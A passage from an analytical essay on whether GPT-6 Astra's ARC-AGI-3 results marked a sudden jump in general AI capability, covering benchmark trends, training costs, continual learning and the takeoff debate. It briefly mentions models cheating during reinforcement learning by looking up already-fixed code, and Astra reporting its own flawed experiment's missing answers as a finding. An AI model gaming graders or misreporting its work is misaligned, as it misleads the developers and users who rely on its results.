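Novelty scores have risen steeply twice, with OpenAI's o3 at the end of 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each rise is a rough natural experiment for the jump claim. If a model suddenly gets much better at forming new abstractions, and this makes every other skill easy to acquire, its results in programming, science and office work should jump too, at once or soon afterward.

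The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient place to look, because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. The institute Epoch AI estimates a capability for every model, and a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability from there. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but a ten-point gain is meant to represent the same amount of progress anywhere on it. When the index was new, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of software task a model can finish in half of its attempts.

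Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 but not ARC-AGI-3. So o3's success on the grid puzzles raised its ECI a little, but Astra's success on the ARC-AGI-3 games could not directly affect its ECI.

Benchmark scores normally move together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks in different fields. Some of this correlation arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. The correlations imply that one score rarely jumps alone, but they don't prove that a single ability lies behind all the scores.

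### Faster progress after 2024

The first rise came early in a period of faster progress. Among models that answer directly, the best ECI score rose by about 6 points a year between 2023 and early 2025. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's 2026 update, estimates that the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.6, so the pace roughly doubled on both measures.

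The initial jump in general capabilities was much smaller than the rise in ARC-AGI scores suggests. In September 2024, the trend line for reasoning models began 4.7 ECI points above the older line, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. If the unreleased o3 preview from December 2024 was already as capable as the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which has an ECI of 147, it was about two years ahead of the older trend. On ARC-AGI-1, the preview was 57 years ahead of the trend for earlier GPT models. AI Impacts requires a jump of ten years' progress for a substantial discontinuity.

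The difference comes largely from ARC-AGI's slope. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, apparently version 1, with WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The formula predicts an ARC-AGI score of 3% for GPT-4o, which has an ECI of 129, and 59% for the released o3. Their actual scores were 5% and 53%. This check is partly circular, because Epoch fitted the curve to results like these. Still, it means that a general improvement of 18 ECI points would have looked like a breakthrough on the grid puzzles even if models had gained no special ability to handle novelty.

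Training models to reason probably did speed up progress in many fields at once, which supports people who expect a single change of method to have large effects. But the gains were spread over nearly two years and 13 successive record holders, none of which beat the previous one by more than about six points. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning. It expects progress to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once that spending is a sizable share of the total and can no longer grow so quickly.

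### Astra was on schedule

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an ECI of 166, the highest of any model at the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 162. At the normal rate of 14 points a year, Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 equals about seven weeks of progress, and its lead over Sol about three and a half months. Sol was already eight weeks old, so the normal trend accounts for about half of Astra's lead over it.

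Epoch's forecast, based on data from September 1, two days before Astra's release, put the trend at 165.3 on September 3, with a 90% range from 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score was therefore less than three weeks ahead of that trend. A model a full year ahead would have scored about 179. Estimates for individual models are uncertain by around three points either way, so Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 could be noise, but that uncertainty is too small to obscure a one-year leap.

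An index can miss a jump if models already score close to 100% on most of its tests. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because Astra clearly had room to improve in software engineering, where Lee gives it 164, against 167 for Fable 5.1. In mathematics it set a record of 170. Each score is the overall ECI of a model we would expect to do that well in the field. The trend line passed 164 in early August 2026 and reaches 170 at the start of 2027, so Astra was about four months early in mathematics and one month late in software.

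The ability may have existed before it showed up on the test in September. Sol could already score 95% on the public games when other people's software organized its work. But measuring over a longer period makes little difference. The best ECI rose from 158.6 in March 2026, when no commercial model could score more than 0.5% on version 3, to 166 six months later, a rate of about 15 points a year.

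Comparing models with each other gives the same impression:

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 | ECI | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 162 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | About 162 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with reasoning carried forward | 166 | 53 |

Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol on the novelty test, but their ECI scores are nearly the same. Astra's ECI score is four points higher than Sol's. For that gain to explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, version 3 would need a slope of about 0.75, more than three times that of ARC-AGI. Version 3's scoring formula pushes weak results toward zero, which may explain some of the rise. Apart from that, Astra improved far more at unfamiliar games than in general.

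### Level with its predecessor, or six points ahead

The company Artificial Analysis runs its own tests and combines the results into two indices. Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of the release, put Astra level with Sol at 61 on the Intelligence Index, five points behind Fable 5.1. Astra scored 67 on the Coding Agent Index, two points more than Sol. The French trade publication LeMagIT reported the next day, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that independent evaluators had seen no major advance.

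Astra and Sol were tied on the Intelligence Index until Artificial Analysis revised it. On the new version, Astra and Fable 5.1 each score 53 and Sol scores 47. One change was a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which a model completes complex jobs by typing commands into a computer. Astra scored 59.1% on it and Sol 39.9%. Terminal-Bench makes up 10% of the index, so it accounts for about two points of Astra's six-point lead over Sol. The company also replaced a customer-support test on which Astra had done slightly worse than Sol.

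The revised index is probably the better guide, since its tasks are harder and more of them are private. On that index, Astra looks like a substantial improvement on Sol but not unusual, because Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis had tested two days earlier, has the same score. The 19-point gain on Terminal-Bench is also hard to interpret, since it's only one benchmark. A gain that size would take fewer than four extra ECI points if Terminal-Bench had ARC-AGI's slope, but almost ten if it had WeirdML's.

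Astra's results on individual tests were also mixed. It gained six points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and gave false answers much less often when it didn't know something. Its rating on multi-week office projects with thousands of files rose by about 80 Elo points, which implies it would win roughly 61% of comparisons with its predecessor. But its rating on a test of work from 44 occupations fell by about the same amount, and it lost two or three points on scientific programming and on reasoning about long documents. Developers' choices about what to train for could easily produce this pattern, whereas a new ability that helped with everything should have produced fewer losses.

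Later versions are still better at some kinds of work than others. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor that scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

Astra's efficiency improved more than its scores did. It used a third as many tokens as Sol on the Coding Agent Index, but only about 10% fewer on the original Intelligence Index. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for Sol. The claim of a sudden jump depends on efficiency at learning tasks, but these figures measure only efficiency at carrying them out.

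### Thinking without writing

A narrower measurement gives the best evidence that something changed abruptly. Models normally write out their reasoning before they answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without this step. Its time horizon, meaning how long a person takes on problems that Astra can solve about half the time, was probably between 15 and 40 minutes, but could be as short as 8 minutes or as long as an hour. The range is wide because most of the test was too easy for Astra.

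Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If Astra's true figure is around 30 minutes, it came more than three years ahead of that forecast, and even the bottom of its range is more than a year ahead. The largest gains came on problems where each step depends on the last, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. This fits with Astra's score of 35% on ARC-AGI-3 with reasoning off, far above Sol's score with reasoning on.

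This is still not a substantial discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard, but it is much further from the trend than anything in the ECI. The two results are compatible because a model that can't work out ten steps silently can usually write them down. Earlier models therefore had a substitute for the new ability, and Astra gained mainly in speed and cost. The jump claim requires an ability that has no good substitute. Taking more steps silently is also different from forming a new concept, although it might well be necessary for forming one.

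METR's regular series is a poor way to check for a change within a few weeks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements may appear long after a release and that METR skips some models altogether.

### Mathematics moved first

The case for a broad jump is strongest in mathematics. Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, and OpenAI says it helped solve long-standing open problems before its release. Proofs of open problems are better evidence than benchmark scores that a model can handle new problems, because nobody could have trained it on the answers.

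But the timing doesn't fit a jump in September. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's comparison, reports scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and 73.2% for Opus 5. These percentages are consistent with 40 of 41 problems solved by Astra, 36 by each Fable model and 30 by Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, so most of the rise came at least twelve weeks before Astra. Older results don't help show when the rise began, because errors affected 40% of the problems in the first edition of Tier 4 and scores on the corrected edition aren't comparable.

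Sol had also solved well-known open problems in mathematics by the time OpenAI looked into its 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3. The mathematical results therefore came before the steep rise on ARC-AGI-3 and at about the same time as the rise on ARC-AGI-2, where the best score went from 54% in December 2025 to more than 90% in July 2026.

Sol could do new mathematics but failed at games that people pick up in minutes. This was partly because the harness deleted its reasoning after every move, but even with its reasoning preserved, Sol scored only 38% on the easier public games. The kind of novelty probably explains the rest. In mathematics, the rules are fixed and written down, and a model can draw on a vast literature. Software or another model can often check an argument, so developers can provide enormous amounts of practice. In an unfamiliar game, the player has to discover the rules and what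 counts as winning.

Mathematics is close to the best possible field for existing training methods, so a model could get much better at it without getting better at learning in general. The argument that the ingredient arrived in early 2026, and that mathematics was simply the first field to benefit, would be more convincing if learning had been difficult in mathematics. The mathematical results do show that a model can produce something new without doing well on ARC-AGI-3, which makes "handling novelty" look less like a single ability.

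### Work at Epoch

Epoch has also tested models on its own employees' work, which usually has no exact answer to check against. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, expanded this into a collection of regular jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the models by the standards they apply to colleagues, and a score of 100% would mean a model could take over the job. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first with 65%.

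Astra's pilot experiment is a good example of what went wrong. Astra gave the models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer, and then reported this as an important finding about the models. A person new to the work might also set the token limit too low, but would probably wonder why so many answers were missing.

Hong and colleagues found that the models did best at clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse when they had to exercise judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many of Epoch's charts as a style guide but produced a cluttered graph that no designer there would have made. The grid puzzles also require finding a rule in a few examples, and the leading models solve more than 90% of them. But a house style is vaguer than a rule about colored squares, and a model can't test a proposed chart against a correct answer.

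*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the two with the highest ECI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two have roughly the same ECI. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

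This is one organization's work, and its staff may be strict in judging something that might replace them. But the reuse of old ideas is relevant to fluid abstraction, because if a model could form new concepts as easily in research as it did in the games, we would expect its ideas to be a strength. Fable 5.2 also beats GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 when both must use the standard harness, which makes them depend on the notes they write to themselves. Useful notes matter in long projects too, though two models are far too few to establish a connection.

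Progress at this kind of work may look sudden when it comes, because a model fails a job with many requirements if it misses even one. Epoch has already dropped one task, making basic charts, from the collection because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try.

### Three ways to read the record

On the simplest reading, the jump claim failed its first good test. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer actions than people and wrote compact descriptions of how they worked, but its broader scores fell almost exactly on the earlier trend. This is strong evidence against the boldest version of the claim, that a system with human-level fluid abstraction would immediately be far ahead of its predecessors at everything. It is weaker evidence against a jump from some larger advance, since Astra's ability may have developed in stages from Sol's.

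A second reading is that the tests didn't measure the missing ingredient. Chollet has said that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows only that a system's fluid intelligence is above zero, and ARC Prize plans to make invention the subject of ARC-AGI-4. This reading is worth taking seriously because training on similar puzzles probably explains some of the success on versions 1 and 2, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many small games Astra practiced on. Epoch's results also suggest that something is still missing.

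Whenever a system passes a test, someone can reply that it didn't do so in the way the test's designer meant. In 2019 Chollet suggested that a program able to solve ARC at human level could learn many everyday tasks from a few demonstrations. Several models now solve the puzzles at that level but can't learn Epoch's chart style from many examples. Either the suggestion was wrong or the models solved the puzzles in a way he hadn't meant, and nobody had agreed beforehand how to tell which was true.

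People who favor the second reading could make it testable by naming a test and a passing score in advance, fixing the harness, and asking developers to disclose any training on similar tasks. They would also need to say beforehand which other measures should rise, by how much and by when. For example, they might agree that the jump claim is wrong if a model matches people on ARC-AGI-4 under those conditions and the best ECI a year later is still within the range that the earlier trend predicted.

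A faster check would use existing models. Researchers could pair models that have similar ECI scores but very different novelty scores, as Sol and Opus 5 did in July. They could then give both models the same unfamiliar job and the same hours of practice, and measure how much each improves. If the models with higher novelty scores learn much faster than their partners, the novelty tests do measure something like the ingredient, which would be evidence against the second reading. If they learn no faster, the second reading gains support. Epoch already has a suitable task in EBR-bench, which tests whether models improve through repeated attempts at a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, before Astra's release, that models struggled to do so.

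The third reading is that the effects lag. Delays in business and science are easy to imagine, but a delay in test scores needs a different explanation, because the same finished model takes all the tests within a few weeks. One explanation is that most benchmarks measure what a model can already do and give it little chance to learn, just as a gifted new employee may do no better than anyone else on the first day. If so, Astra's ECI should have been ordinary, and the index should start to climb faster once developers use the new ability to teach their models more.

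That prediction can be proved wrong, but December 2026 is too early to judge it. Even if the pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on the day of Astra's release, the best score would stay inside Epoch's 90% range until about the end of February 2027, because the range is wide and widens with time.

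## What would cheap skill acquisition change?

Even an excellent learner could get an ordinary ECI score on the day of its release. According to step 3 of the jump argument, such a system would then pick up new skills using few resources, and according to step 4, those skills would quickly add up to broad capability. Both steps depend on how many resources an AI system needs to learn a new skill today, and on how much of that is due to slow learning.

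### The price of a skill

Language models get most of their general knowledge from pretraining. To make a model good at a particular kind of work, developers pay experts to demonstrate it and train the model to imitate them. They then use reinforcement learning, which needs an environment (software the model can act in) and a set of tasks, each with instructions and an automatic grader.

Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this business for an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, give the example of a copy of Airbnb's website. One task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates. The model clicks around the copy, and the grader checks its answer. The model attempts each task dozens of times, and developers want it to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts so that it has something to learn from. They also have to prevent cheating. A model that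 is supposed to fix a bug may look up a later version of the program that already contains the fix.

A copied website costs about $20,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned $300,000 for a faithful copy of a program as complicated as Slack. Each task costs another $200 to $2,000, and occasionally $20,000.

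The computing used to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, forecast that by 2026 a typical attempt at a task would use 500,000 tokens, worth $7.50 at the price one developer charged its customers. At 64 attempts, a task would use $480 of computing, or $2,400 if the developer used it in five training runs. Their company, Mechanize, sells environments and wants developers to spend more on each one, so the estimate may be too high.

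Suppose a developer can train a model to master one complicated office program with 1,000 tasks. The environment costs $300,000, the tasks $1 million ($1,000 each), and the computing $2.4 million, for a total of $3.7 million. If customers use the skill ten million times, each use costs 37 cents. Dwarkesh Patel grants in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2026) that inefficient training can be very profitable for this reason. But if only one laboratory needs the skill and uses it 2,000 times, each use costs $1,850.

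Patel gives a real example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the biologist would have another small task the next week. People are valuable partly because nobody has to build a training program for every part of their job.

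Training also takes time. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) describes Mechanize's method as one engineer spending a week on an environment that corrects one observed failure. AI can speed up this work in some fields. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) describes AI agents that built fast versions of games for less than $10 of computing each. However, most of those games had an existing program to check the new version against, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees complained that many AI-written copies of websites were too buggy to use.

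This expense ultimately comes from how much data models need. Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, at least 50,000 times as much. Including everything a person sees would narrow the gap, but people born blind or deaf are no less intelligent.

Larger networks need less data, but Patel argues that size can't close the gap with people. In the standard formula for pretraining, a model's prediction error is the sum of a fixed minimum, a part that shrinks as the network grows, and a part that shrinks as the data grow. An infinitely large network would eliminate only the part that depends on network size. Compared with a network trained at the usual balance of size and data, it would need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. If the formula holds, people must learn differently,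 which supports the missing-ingredient claim.

### A system that learns on the job

The alternative is continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release and retains what it learns. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) called the lack of it a huge bottleneck. He had spent over 100 hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts or choose clips for his podcast, and rated their work five out of ten. His human editors also started out imperfect, but they noticed what his audience liked and improved. A model could pick up his taste during a session but lost it when the session ended.

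He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. He thought that if AI progress stopped that day, fewer than a quarter of white-collar jobs would disappear, no matter how much data companies collected.

Patel wrote that solving the problem would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models". An AI that learned as people do could work in thousands of jobs at once and combine what all its copies had learned, so one system would in effect be learning every job in the world. He thought it might soon become a superintelligence even without better algorithms.

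Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a similar system in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with Patel. He imagined "a superintelligent 15-year-old" who knows little but is eager to learn, and whom people send off to become a programmer or a doctor. By this standard, a superintelligence need not be able to do every job when it is released. It would learn each one through a period of trial and error.

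Sutskever compared today's models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He also pointed out that people learn mathematics and programming well, although evolution can't have prepared them for either. He took this as a sign that humans have a better general way of learning, and said he had ideas about what it was but couldn't discuss them.

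Neither man expects the finished system to appear suddenly. Sutskever said that any plan would include a gradual release. Patel expected companies to rush out "a broken early version", which would give plenty of warning. By December 2025 he was comparing continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He thought continual learning might take another five to ten years to reach the human level, with competitors copying each advance. He agreed that a sudden, complete solution would decide the race between companies, but he didn't expect one. So Patel accepts steps 3 and 4 almost in full and rejects step 2.

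Others expected it sooner. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In June 2026 Patel still described it as the next big breakthrough.

### Memory without forgetting

Developers might be able to avoid the problem. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become worth the salary, and a model might learn the job as well if those six months fit in its context window. In that case, a breakthrough in short-run adaptation would be enough to make skills easy to acquire. *When Memories Get Good* proposes a version of this that relies on long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation, and needs no theoretical advance.

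The difficulty is storage. Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) compares the two kinds of memory in Llama 3 70B, an open model. Each token in its context window takes up 320 kilobytes, while training leaves an average of 0.075 bits per token in the weights, about 35 million times less. At 320 kilobytes per token, a job that produced ten million tokens would need 3.2 terabytes to hold its context. Newer designs compress the context. Summaries take almost no space, but they can omit important details. Patel found that a coding assistant would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary had left out the reason for it.

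Updating the weights takes little space, but one person's work provides too little data for present methods, and the update can erase other skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model that suggests edits in the programming tool Cursor does learn from its users, but it handles over 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from all users, namely which suggestions people accept.

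One promising method is self-distillation. After a long session, developers train the original model to make the same predictions it made with the whole session in its context. This needs no grader and gives the model feedback on every token instead of one score at the end. Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up, and pass on what it had learned to every other copy.

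The value of such sharing depends on how many rare problems a job contains. A reader on Dwarkesh Podcast quotes Patel as expecting the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal and the millionth to learn almost nothing new, and replies that many jobs have a long tail of unusual cases. Suppose a crisis comes up once in 100,000 working weeks. One employee will almost certainly never see it, but a thousand copies will see it about once in two years, and a million copies about ten times in the first week.

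### How much faster would the whole process be?

Learning is only part of the delay before a new skill is useful. Someone also has to give the system access to the right records, connect it to other software, get approval and check the results. If learning takes a share f of the total time and becomes k times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. Computer scientists use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a program gains when only part of it speeds up.

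Suppose it takes ten months to put a skill to use, and six of those are spent learning it, so f is 0.6. If learning becomes 100 times faster, those six months shrink to about two days, but the other four months remain. The whole process becomes about 2.5 times faster, and even instant learning would hardly improve on that.

| Share of time spent learning (f) | Learning 10 times faster | Learning 100 times faster | Instant learning |
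|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

AI Impacts counts a jump of more than ten years ahead of the old trend as a substantial discontinuity. To get that far ahead within a year, people would have to put new skills to use more than 11 times as fast as before. This would require an f of at least 0.92 if learning became 100 times faster, and no value of f would be high enough if it became only ten times faster. At an f of 0.6, getting ten years ahead would take almost seven years even with learning 100 times faster.

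The main weakness of this calculation is that it covers one skill at a time, while cheap learning would also let people pursue far more skills at once. Suppose developers can afford to teach 100 new skills a year, and cheap learning lets them start 10,000. If f is 0.6 for every skill, all of them will be ready after about four months. The time per skill has fallen by a factor of 2.5, but the number of skills has risen a hundredfold, and that increase in number is the best argument for step 4.

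Two things would make the resulting jump smaller. Developers already teach the most valuable skills first, so the additional 9,900 would be worth less on average. The other delays also vary instead of all lasting four months, so some skills would be ready the next day and others in five years, which would spread the gains out.

Learning may also be a smaller part of the problem than Patel thought. One reply to his 2025 essay on Dwarkesh Podcast argued that AI usually failed at software projects because it got confused or managed its work badly, even on jobs that took a person only three hours. Models have since become much better at such jobs without continual learning, so at least some of what looked like a learning problem could be solved in other ways.

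### What practice can't hurry

A task suits today's training if a computer can check the result and the model can try again from the same starting point. Patel calls the second property "grindable". A thousand copies of a model can each try to fix the same bug in an identical copy of a program, but they can't each run the same election campaign. Many important results also take months or years to arrive, and by then it is hard to tell which decision caused them.

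A system that learned from fewer examples would need fewer campaigns, but Reed argues that many tasks leave no record to learn from. Programmers' code is a record of their work, but the text about most other work is commentary. He compares training on such text to teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Some information, such as whether customers will buy a new product, doesn't exist until people act, so no amount of thinking can extract it from old data.

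*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by the research group Forethought, offers the strongest reply. It assumes that AI already has a learning method as efficient as a person's. If 1,000 people in each job then wore cameras and recorded their screens for four months, the system would have over 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Trained networks transfer poorly to new tasks, but this wouldn't matter because learning methods transfer well. For example, the AlphaZero method learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Forethought guesses that in competitive industries AI could learn to automate most work within about a year of getting such a method.

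That would solve the shortage of data for many jobs, but 300 years of experience collected in four months contains no result that took longer than four months to appear. Recording a thousand teachers for that long would provide an enormous number of lessons but not one complete school year. More copies can gather more feedback, but not sooner. An accurate simulation helps, but nobody has one of a school or a market comparable to what EfficientZero, a game-playing program, used for Atari games. EfficientZero could probably beat a human beginner after two hours with an unfamiliar game because it played dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one.

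A quick learner must also store what it learns. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt describes progress as a loop in which a system uses its knowledge to think, produces new knowledge by thinking or acting, and stores it for next time. AlphaGo worked this way, because the games it played became training data for a better network. Cotton-Barratt imagines a system that is far cleverer than any person but knows only what people knew in the year 600. It would lack all the standard answers to problems, and rediscovering them each time would waste a lot of computing power.

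Fluid abstraction would therefore speed up this loop, but the system would still have to build up its store of knowledge, much as Sutskever's teenager would still have to study medicine. The loop can also run without a breakthrough. Cotton-Barratt thinks it plausible that AI could transform the world by working out and storing a great deal of new knowledge, even without a strongly superhuman ability to reason on the spot. In that case, skills would become easier to acquire little by little, which is consistent with the gradual view.

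The effect would also depend on how quickly organizations adopted the system. Patel dismisses slow adoption as an excuse for models that aren't good enough. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on because it could read a firm's files in minutes and managers could copy one that had already worked well. This is convincing for work that a new employee could start immediately, but less so where the employer needs a license or has to rearrange other people's work first.

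Companies may also refuse to hand over the data. Forethought notes that AI firms currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data, since a shared model could pass a company's methods to its competitors. It expects many companies to agree to exclusive deals, in which the AI uses what it learns only inside that company. Such deals would speed up adoption, but they would prevent the sharing that Patel's picture of one AI learning every job depends on.

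### Where learning is most of the delay

The share f is close to 1 when the AI already has access to the work, the results are visible within minutes and mistakes are easy to undo. Suppose a company's AI assistant can already open its files and edit its videos. If the assistant needs 30 days to learn the house style and setting up the new job takes one day, f is about 0.97. Making learning 100 times faster would cut the total from 31 days to 1.3, a 24-fold improvement. Much programming, data analysis, translation and customer support is similar, especially where people already use AI for part of it.

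At the other extreme, suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, and researchers spend one of those years learning what they need to know. Here f is 0.1, and instant learning would save only that one year. Farming and construction also have low values of f, because crops need time to grow and concrete needs time to set. At first, a breakthrough would probably cause a jump in work done on computers and much slower change elsewhere.

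Most office jobs contain both kinds of work. An AI bookkeeper might learn to make a company's daily entries in an afternoon but not see the year-end accounts until months later. It could prepare by studying the records from earlier years. A manager's job is harder to learn in advance, because much of it consists of conversations that nobody wrote down and decisions whose results took years to appear.

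## Would weaker versions come first, or is capacity waiting to be used?

The size of a jump in capabilities depends partly on what people were already using. Suppose a company releases an AI bookkeeper that learns a firm's accounts in an afternoon. Few customers will notice much difference if the best rival product needs two days, but the release will seem revolutionary if the best rival needs a custom training program that takes a year. The size of the jump also depends on how much computing power and knowledge the new system can draw on immediately.

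### Slightly worse AI

Christiano set out the best-known case for gradual change in his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He reasoned that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and that a slightly worse version of something enormously valuable is usually still very valuable. He concluded that people will already be using very powerful AI before anyone builds an overwhelmingly powerful one.

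He turned this into a prediction that world economic output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He called this "slow takeoff", which is a little misleading because doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and the world economy normally grows by about 3%.

Part of the argument that weaker versions would come first is financial. In a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated, Christiano imagines that someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, half that money would probably have been enough to train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. That AI would have made enormous profits over those six months, so somebody would have built it first.

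He reasoned similarly about generality. If the ability to learn almost anything is extremely useful, developers will accept high cost and low speed to get it, so the first system to have it will be slow, expensive and not very intelligent.

Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule. He did not treat the argument as conclusive, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

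### Precursors without effects

Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors, but he thinks one could be very close to the final system and still have far less effect. The first nuclear reactor, in Chicago, was almost identical an hour before it started up, but it could not yet sustain a reaction. Small differences compound in a chain reaction. If you start with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 0.999 new ones on average, fewer than one will remain after 10,000 generations. With an average of 1.001, there will be about 22 million.

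He also doubts that having most of the ideas brings most of the results. No currency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and reached a tenth of its transactions. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights could likewise be of little use.

Yudkowsky's other main point is that laws and institutions can keep weaker systems from having much effect. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and testing and approval take up the rest of the development time, so an AI that designs one in an hour would save almost no time. An AI that builds houses would need the same permits as a human builder. He therefore expected ordinary economic growth until an AI became powerful enough to bypass these obstacles.

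The Bitcoin comparison is weaker than it looks because people want the currency that others use. A nearly equal rival may therefore attract almost nobody, while a slightly worse translation program is still useful. The reactor is a better example because a process that feeds on its own output does have a threshold. The need for permits could keep weak AI from changing the economy much, which would count against Christiano's prediction about output. But that wouldn't mean the AI itself would improve abruptly, and anyone testing it could still see it get better.

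Christiano claimed that general learning ability will first appear in a weak system. Yudkowsky found this very plausible but thought it offered little reassurance, because the developers could then give that system a hundred times as much computing power. The question of overhang is whether they could do so quickly.

### What the two men expected in 2021

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano predicted a series of bad programming assistants, each slightly better than the last, which would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelming. OpenAI had just released Codex, an early model of this kind. Yudkowsky saw it as surprisingly strong and as having appeared in one day. Christiano replied that it was an impressive demonstration but still not useful. He thought developers usually build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would have a very large impact, and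 that its impact grows as they improve it.

Christiano also expected vast investment in AI research. He estimated spending at around $10 billion a year and imagined it rising to trillions before the most dramatic changes. Yudkowsky said his model nearly ruled that out.

Christiano's expectations have held up better so far. Programming assistants went from finishing a few lines of code to working alone for hours, through many versions that people paid for, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. But both men were forecasting the early stages, and Yudkowsky had said his more confident predictions were about what happens later.

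They also disagreed about DeepMind's rapid progress in Go. Christiano argued that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. A large company had put far more money into Go than anyone before it, and he thought this could not happen again in an industry where everyone already spends heavily. But his explanation still allows for a jump from a neglected approach to AI, because people would have spent little on that approach.

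### Byrnes's scenario

Byrnes expects the decisive advance to come from such an approach. In *Foom and Doom 1*, he imagines a small group working on an algorithm like the one in the human cortex, while most people take language models for granted and pay little attention to anything else. In 2025, he guessed that the advance was probably 5 to 25 years away.

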